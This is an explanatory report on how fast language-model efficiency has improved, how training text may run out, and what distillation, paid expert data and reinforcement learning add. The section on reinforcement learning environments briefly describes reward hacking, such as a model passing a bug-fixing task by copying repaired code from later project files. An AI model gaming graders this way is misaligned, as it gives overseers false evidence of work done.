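The gain grows by about 58% every year. Anyone measuring each new model against an LSTM would conclude that methods were steadily improving, even though nobody had invented anything since year 0. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have got the 62-fold gain once and nothing afterwards. In a similar case from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve at all when measured against dense Transformers, because its gain over them stays at twofold.

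The 2022 correction to the scaling laws was also more valuable for larger training runs. Developers who followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues trained models that were too large on too little text. According to Forethought, this wasted almost no compute at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, correcting the balance of parameters and text 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, which is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for a decade.

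The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, and their LSTM data stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gap between the exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Developers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and a well-tuned LSTM might scale better.

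The historical data can't show how much of the measured progress depended on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well as its chosen formula. Because compute and time rose together, a formula with fixed exponents attributes any extra benefit from scale to the passage of time.

### Newer estimates and what they measure

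Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis using their capability scale instead of loss. They assumed that capability = k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

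The value of k is estimated from only twelve models, and the result depends heavily on it. The Llama 2 family alone would give an estimate of fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone would give twentyfold. The overall range is from no progress to fiftyfold. The method also uses the same k for every date, so it can't distinguish new inventions from old ones that help more at larger scale. It does, however, capture some of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

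An estimate by Scher, listed by Epoch AI, gives higher figures. For each level of capability, Scher draws a line through the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

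Critics objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough beside them. Leaving both out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but did not change the median, so the result did not depend on them. Outliers are still a problem for the method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

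Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so this result doesn't show that the leading developer could reach a new level with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. Newer models also use more inference compute and may be better prepared for the tests.

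Experiments with small models give much lower rates. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete publicly to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. With the data and model size fixed, the records are consistent with an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 in 2019. Nearly all of the speed-up during the contest came from needing fewer operations, not from getting more operations per second out of the chips. Some of the winning methods probably work only at this size, and a contest with a fixed model size can't measure gains that grow with scale.

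Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public text datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 in total, or 1.24 a year. Newer text reduced it more, and the two together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year. These experiments start after the switch to Transformers and use small compute budgets, so they leave out most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

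Patel and Han also point out that an efficiency factor understates the value of much model research. Very large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. A technique that prevents these problems may save no operations in a small run that would have worked anyway, but a large run might be impossible without it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how much it costs to use a model, rather than how much compute it takes to train one. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. On a science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring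 group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

Developers can lower the cost of running a model by using more compute to train it, as they do when they train a small model on extra text.

### The sceptical account

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that genuine improvements in learning algorithms have been slow. Byrnes allows for two large steps, the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws, and estimates that everything else since 2018 adds up to less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30% a year. That includes up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, 1.5-fold for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and twofold for techniques they left out. Byrnes puts data and reinforcement learning in separate categories and does not deny that they have made models much better.

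This is hard to reconcile with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that better methods and more efficient use of hardware gave about a fourfold gain each year. He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements of 1.2-fold or twofold, and occasionally tenfold. Seven years at fourfold a year would have produced a 16,000-fold gain. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice, once as hardware and once as method.

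Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed and then buys twice as many. The extra communication between chips slows them to 40%, and engineers rewrite the software to bring them back to 60%. The company now performs twice as many operations as before. An analyst who records a doubling of compute and then adds a 1.5-fold gain for the engineers' work will report a threefold increase instead of a twofold one. New chips that calculate faster with less precise numbers cause a similar problem. Engineers have to adapt the training method to benefit from them, and the analyst can count the speedup under hardware or methods, but not both.

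Published figures fit the idea that much of this work only keeps up with growth. A commenter on the essay collected the share of top speed that training runs achieved: 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Forecasts that multiply separate trends can count the same gains twice if the trends overlap. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for algorithms to get roughly tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

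Byrnes's account has weak points too. Amodei gave fourfold as the rate for 2025, so it may not apply to all seven years. A commenter listed about 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including an optimiser called Muon that might give a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that their study stops in 2023. Byrnes's essay also relies on experiments with tiny models, so it may underrate changes that help only large ones. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents the numbers as rough guesses.

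### Nanochat: 600 times cheaper than GPT-2

Nanochat is a small language model whose training code the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which at $8 per chip per hour would have cost about $43,000. Training nanochat takes three hours on a machine with eight H100s and costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests this split:

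| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better training text | 8× | 1.35× |
| All together | 600× | 2.49× |

The two prices alone imply a 2.5-fold improvement a year, close to the historical estimate for algorithms, but this includes more than better learning algorithms. In Byrnes's split, learning algorithms account for an improvement of about 1.25-fold a year, which is half the combined multiplier and only a quarter of the total saving when counted in doublings.

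Only the 600-fold total comes from recorded prices. Byrnes chose the individual factors to show that this total could fit a slow rate of algorithmic progress, so the example can't prove that the rate was slow. The hardware figure is also open to dispute. Judging by rental prices and advertised top speeds, a dollar bought about 11 times as many operations on an H100 in 2024 as on GPT-2's chips in 2019, which would leave about 55-fold for everything else instead of 100-fold.

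### The case for faster progress

Anson Ho, first author of both the historical estimate and the study based on the capability scale, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and better data.

A recent model can be much better than an old one trained with the same compute, which is one argument that algorithms have improved quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam. Comparing it with other GPT models suggests that algorithms have become two to five times more efficient each year. Several other methods, with different weaknesses, give similar or higher rates.

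Ho accepts that steady invention probably can't explain such rates. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks are built in broadly similar ways. Ho thinks better data explains most of the difference and gains from scale explain some of the rest. But gains from scale can't be the whole explanation, because models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

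### Which estimates conflict

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from individual changes | 2.1× |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer or the 2022 correction | Under about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Training recipes for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.24× |
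| NanoGPT speedrun | Compute for one small model with fixed data | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability, without distilled models | 6× |
| Scher, as listed by Epoch AI | Catching up with earlier models, with distillation allowed | 16× (median) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of use for a given score, after hardware | 3× |

Most of these figures can be true together because they measure different things. The small-model rates leave out the switch to Transformers and most of the benefit of scale. The sixfold estimate includes better data and some reinforcement learning, and the catch-up rate adds learning from stronger models. The threefold fall in the price of use matches the older figure for training only by coincidence. Averages across such different quantities are hard to interpret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for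 example, pools four estimates: one for the price of use, one for image classifiers and two for language-model pretraining.

Byrnes and Amodei do seem to disagree about how quickly companies are improving the way they train Transformers. Byrnes's figure is 30% a year, while Amodei's is fourfold a year. The gap would narrow if Amodei's figure included better data or counted some hardware improvements twice, but neither point is clear from Amodei's text.

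Researchers also disagree about how to read the historical trend. If it reflects a steady flow of inventions, methods should keep improving about 2.7-fold a year even if training runs stop growing. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured progress would in that case stop too, until someone found another change as important as the Transformer. Forethought calculates, from an earlier version of their figures, that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to 13, and that nearly all the remaining progress comes from the switch to Transformers. Which reading is right also affects how much AI systems could achieve by doing the research themselves without more chips.

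A larger experiment could test this directly. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 performs 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days, so researchers could train LSTMs with a thousand times the compute used for the existing data. Finding good settings would take many such runs, and LSTMs use these chips less efficiently because they have to process tokens in order. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply that, at that scale, a 2017-style Transformer would match the LSTM with about a seventieth of the compute.

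## Data: quantity, quality and the supply of expert examples

Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In pretraining, a model can learn only the facts and skills that its text contains or implies.

### Why parameters can't replace text

A large model trained on little text starts to memorise it. If the text includes a single report of a chess tournament, the model can lower its training error by storing the report word for word, which doesn't help it predict other reports. This is called overfitting, where the error on the training text keeps falling while the error on unseen text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, produced overfitting by limiting models to 200 million tokens of web text. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss on unseen text by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4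 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Even without overfitting, the Chinchilla law allows only a limited exchange of parameters for text. At the best split of compute, the two penalties in the formula are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no parameter penalty, so the data penalty could roughly double before the loss returned to its old level. The fraction of the original text that the developer would then need is

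(1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

This is about a seventh with the refitted constants and between an eighth and a ninth with the 2022 constants. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and rounds the saving to about tenfold.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people. It uses Google's index of about 250 billion pages to represent the searchable web. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds a little over 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the paper puts the stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive that supplies most open training sets, holds about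 130 trillion tokens.

Removing duplicates and junk would leave developers with only 10% to 40% of this text, but they can train on what remains several times. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, one training run would use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, and would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

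The first version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Epoch AI explains that the date moved later because carefully filtered web text turned out to be good training material and because models can learn from the same text more than once.

By late 2026 the forecast period has begun, but the evidence is mixed. Patel puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is compatible with the forecast, since a training set of 10 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year would reach 58 trillion after two years. Compute is much further from the forecast. Most of 2026's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the level at which text was forecast to run out.

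A small model can be trained on a lot of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model on about 18 trillion tokens. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, leading models use up to 100 times that ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a smaller model on about 180 trillion tokens.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of text already reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs. It adds that limited high-quality text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

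New web text won't keep up with the growth in compute. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3% a year in web text, against a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute. Some kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, good code and languages other than English, are much scarcer than the total suggests, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Website owners have also become warier of AI companies, and an MIT-led study of 14,000 web domains, described in Fortune (2025), found that the supply of data was shrinking.

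Villalobos and colleagues considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks might hold another two quadrillion tokens. Using them would seriously violate people's privacy and, at the forecast growth rates, delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

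### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much models gain from repeated passes over the same text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

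They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* is about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1× |
| 2 | 1.97× |
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 8 | 6.6× |
| 16 | 10.5× |
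| 40 | 14.9× |
| Unlimited | 16× |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text, but passes beyond about 16 add little. The formula overestimates the benefit of very long training because it leaves out overfitting. Some models that went through the text 44 times got worse partway through and finished with a higher loss than the formula predicted.

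Extra parameters lost value even faster than extra passes over the data. With 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, using a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends and training it for more passes gave a lower loss. Adding computer code to the training data could double the effective amount of text, even for tests that contained only ordinary language.

Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer could get with fixed text and unlimited compute. They first strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter keeps a large value only if many examples support it, which makes memorising single documents harder. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

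They lowered the loss further with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. Models that start from different random parameters tend to learn different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 they had extrapolated from the curve for a single infinitely large model. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match larger ensembles of larger models. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight such models kept 83% of the improvement.

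These savings take a lot of compute. Even the largest single model used about 1,100 times as much as a Chinchilla-sized model would need for one pass over the same text. The experiments also started from 200 million tokens, perhaps a hundred-thousandth of a leading model's training set, so applying the fivefold saving to leading models is an extrapolation. A more practical test continued training an existing model on specialised mathematical text. An ensemble did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

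### Choosing better text

GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. Newer collections start from scrapes of the whole web, which are filtered using a small model that predicts which pages will improve training. In Patel and Han's experiments, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

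Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The gains may overlap, and the measurements are noisy.

Which text is better also depends on the purpose. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including medical papers, patents and court opinions, did worse than the older Reddit-based text in these experiments. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and training on patents is poor preparation for those. Filtering may also matter less for large models, because they have room to store unusual material. If a developer discards most of the text, a large model has to train on the remainder dozens of times, so a larger collection of lower average quality may work better.

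### Text written by models

Models can produce text far faster than people can. According to one 2024 report, OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training new models on such text risks losing rare material. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs once in 10,000 sentences of human writing and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the next model is trained on a sample of 10,000 sentences from the first, there is a 37% chance that the phrase will be missing from its training data. Over several generations of models, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse.

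Villalobos and colleagues suggest reducing the problems of training on synthetic data by mixing in human writing and using more varied material. Synthetic data also works well where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples.

Synthetic text can also be carefully designed. Microsoft's Phi-1, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material, some of it written by another model. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, matching models about ten times its size. Even a model's own output can be useful. When Kim and colleagues trained a new model to imitate one of the same size, the new model had a lower loss than the one it imitated.

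### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a model on examples produced by a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its developers used its answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

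| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but only about a third on the harder AIME. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold saving is more realistic across a broad range of skills, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept all its teacher's abilities. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, are often worse than the full versions at recalling facts.

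Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, doesn't need much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with it. The owner of a strong model can make distillation harder by keeping the model private or selling it only to chosen customers.

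### Paid experts and simulated workplaces

Public text contains many finished spreadsheets and reports but few records of how they were made. Developers therefore pay professionals to write tasks, demonstrate solutions and draw up marking schemes. Patel describes advertisements seeking specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

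Many of these tasks take place in RL environments, simulated settings where a model can act. For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (January 2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use these environments. An environment might be a copy of Excel or of Airbnb's website. A task consists of an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result, often by comparing it with a correct solution. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while programming environments often have only one each because they are easy to set up.

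Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, which is far less than it spends on compute.

Cheap tasks can cost a developer more overall. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, and a faulty task wastes much of it. The interviewees' most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the repaired code in a later version of the project's files. Builders often have to revise a grader many times to close such loopholes.

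Tasks must also be the right difficulty. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. As the model improves, developers may replace tasks it solves about 70% of the time with harder ones.

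Producing good tasks in large numbers is the hardest part of the business. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check their work and whether they secretly used a language model. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to use for training. Mathematics problems are easy to make because they need no simulated software, but one builder of training environments said that practice on them carries over less well to other skills. Demand is growing fastest for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

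### How much algorithmic progress is data progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend billions of dollars on it. Surge AI, which sells expert data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert likewise says that much of the daily work of improving models is producing synthetic data.

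Patel took the argument further in June 2026 by counting reinforcement learning as a way to make data, since the successful attempts are new training examples that the developer uses compute to produce. Byrnes instead counts reinforcement learning as a change to the algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about labels, because the method can't work without tasks and also made those tasks much more useful.

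The two explanations predict different results. If better data is responsible, a model trained with an old recipe on new text should beat one trained with a new recipe on old text. Patel and Han found this, though only in small runs. They also left out expert examples and synthetic text, so they may have underestimated the contribution of data.

Task-specific data should improve test scores more than the prediction of ordinary text, whereas a better network should improve both. Methods seem to account for most of the measured fall in loss up to 2023. In the online discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a commenter points out that the study by Gundlach and colleagues came close to the historical estimate without counting better data. A co-author of the study replied that it covers only loss and can't show what made models more capable. Byrnes also expects better data to improve test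 results and practical use rather than loss.

Patel cites as evidence how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Patel argues that anyone with access to a closed model can collect its answers but not the details of its training. If those details were the main source of progress, catching up should take longer.

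But methods spread quickly too. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks rivals work out the leader's methods and copy them, with distillation providing extra help. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

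When rivals catch up quickly by imitating a strong model, this shows that the model's answers are valuable data for followers, but it is weak evidence of how the leader got ahead. A student model learns from its teacher's answers regardless of what made the teacher good. If OpenAI invented a much better network tomorrow, rivals could still collect its answers and close part of the gap.

The size of the lag in different fields is a little more informative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Longer lags could mean that open developers copied the most popular skills and neglected others, or that the less popular ones need more compute.

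Another commenter in the same online discussion objects that Claude has become better at Pokémon without training on the game. If so, targeted data can't explain every gain, because models also improve at skills developers haven't paid for. Forethought, however, considers the skills that models gain from reinforcement learning still fairly narrow. Better data is probably the larger cause of recent gains on the tests that developers care about, but the evidence is weaker for the largest models, whose training data is secret.

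### When the experts run out

Most improvements in data quality have drawn on skills that people already had. Filtering selects the best existing writing, and paid experts record what they know. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought calls the quality of the best human material the human-quality ceiling. To go beyond it, developers would need models to reason at length about a problem and produce a better demonstration than any person could, or to set tasks harder than building any software that exists today.

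This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and reinforcement learning already produces some solutions better than human ones. But it takes more compute and effort than hiring an expert, so Forethought expects a one-time slowdown as data quality passes the ceiling, after which progress continues. In many fields the best training data is already close to that level, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

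## Reinforcement learning and reasoning time: gains made after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its human examples because it rewards whatever works. An analyst could credit the same gain to compute, data or algorithms, because reinforcement learning draws on all three. The model has to write out huge numbers of attempts, which takes compute, and the training data consists of tasks and graders. The algorithmic part is that applying reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale was a new method when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

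### Learning from checkable answers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a competition maths problem whose answer is 204. A common procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because the software picks each token at random, following the model's probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with 204 and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Say two attempts match.
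3. The program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from every score. The two right attempts now have +0.75 each, and the six wrong ones have −0.25 each.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the right attempts become more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

Subtracting the average makes rare successes count for more. If six of the eight attempts had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.25. If all eight had been right or all wrong, every attempt would have received zero, which is why tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard.

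The procedure rewards every token in a right attempt, including pointless detours. Over many problems this hardly matters, because detours appear about as often in wrong attempts and the adjustments roughly cancel. Useful habits, such as checking a result, are more common in right attempts, so the model uses them more often as it trains. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 network without any human demonstrations of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME maths test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer during training.

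The method therefore depends on pretraining to make the model capable of succeeding some of the time. It also needs a reliable grader. Sholto Douglas, who was working on RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that RL on language models had finally worked, but that the evidence was conclusive only for maths and competitive programming. In both fields, a program can check the result.

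### What longer reasoning adds

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two FLOP per active parameter. When asked for 47 × 36, it can try to produce 1,692 immediately, or it can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282. The second method replaces one difficult step with several easy ones, and each step can use the results already written down.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 200-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute rises about a hundredfold, to what a 10-trillion-parameter model would use for the short answer. But a larger model uses more compute on every question, while a user can save long reasoning for the hard ones.

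A developer can also have the model make several attempts in parallel. If each has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance that at least one is right. One right attempt is enough if a program can check the answers. Otherwise the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%.

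Reasoning time is a recurring cost. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

Better pretraining may reduce the need for written reasoning steps. IT之家 reports that Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally.

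### Large gains at the same loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. GPT-4o and o1 have almost equal loss but very different ability, and Kaplan's reply in December extended this pattern to o3 and three Claude models. The table compares the AECI scores Kaplan gave with those on Epoch AI's public index.

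| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

The two indices agree to within two points on every model, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's own testing. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is also large by historical standards. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5 scores about 119 and the original GPT-4 about 126. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between those two models. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by about twice as much, but the loss did not fall.

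Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the AECI tests used different settings. The difference in data matters little here, because each comparison stays within one company. The settings matter more, because a model that reasons for longer scores higher. For example, Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token reasoning budget, so that model's lead over 3.6 reflects both better training and more inference compute. Neither 3.5 nor 3.6 had such a reasoning mode, and the gain between them was only three or four points.

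Models built on the same pretrained network allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the public index, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from the same network, scores 139.7. Their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model, and the reasoning version scored 144.8 while the other scored 139.0. The gain was smaller for Google's early Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 136.2, about a point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash of December 2024.

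Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores about 27 points higher on the public index. Pretraining may have improved more than the loss suggests, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change in tokens could not explain the differences among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which came after it.

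### What Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about

Pachocki thinks new abilities come from pretraining and that later training draws them out. GPT-4, for instance, was good enough at using written reasoning that OpenAI decided to develop the skill further, which led to reasoning models. When OpenAI began using a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model started solving open mathematical problems that researchers had been giving to its predecessors for over a year. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

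Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The two scientists agree on most of the facts but differ over how much a shared limit on AI development should rely on loss.

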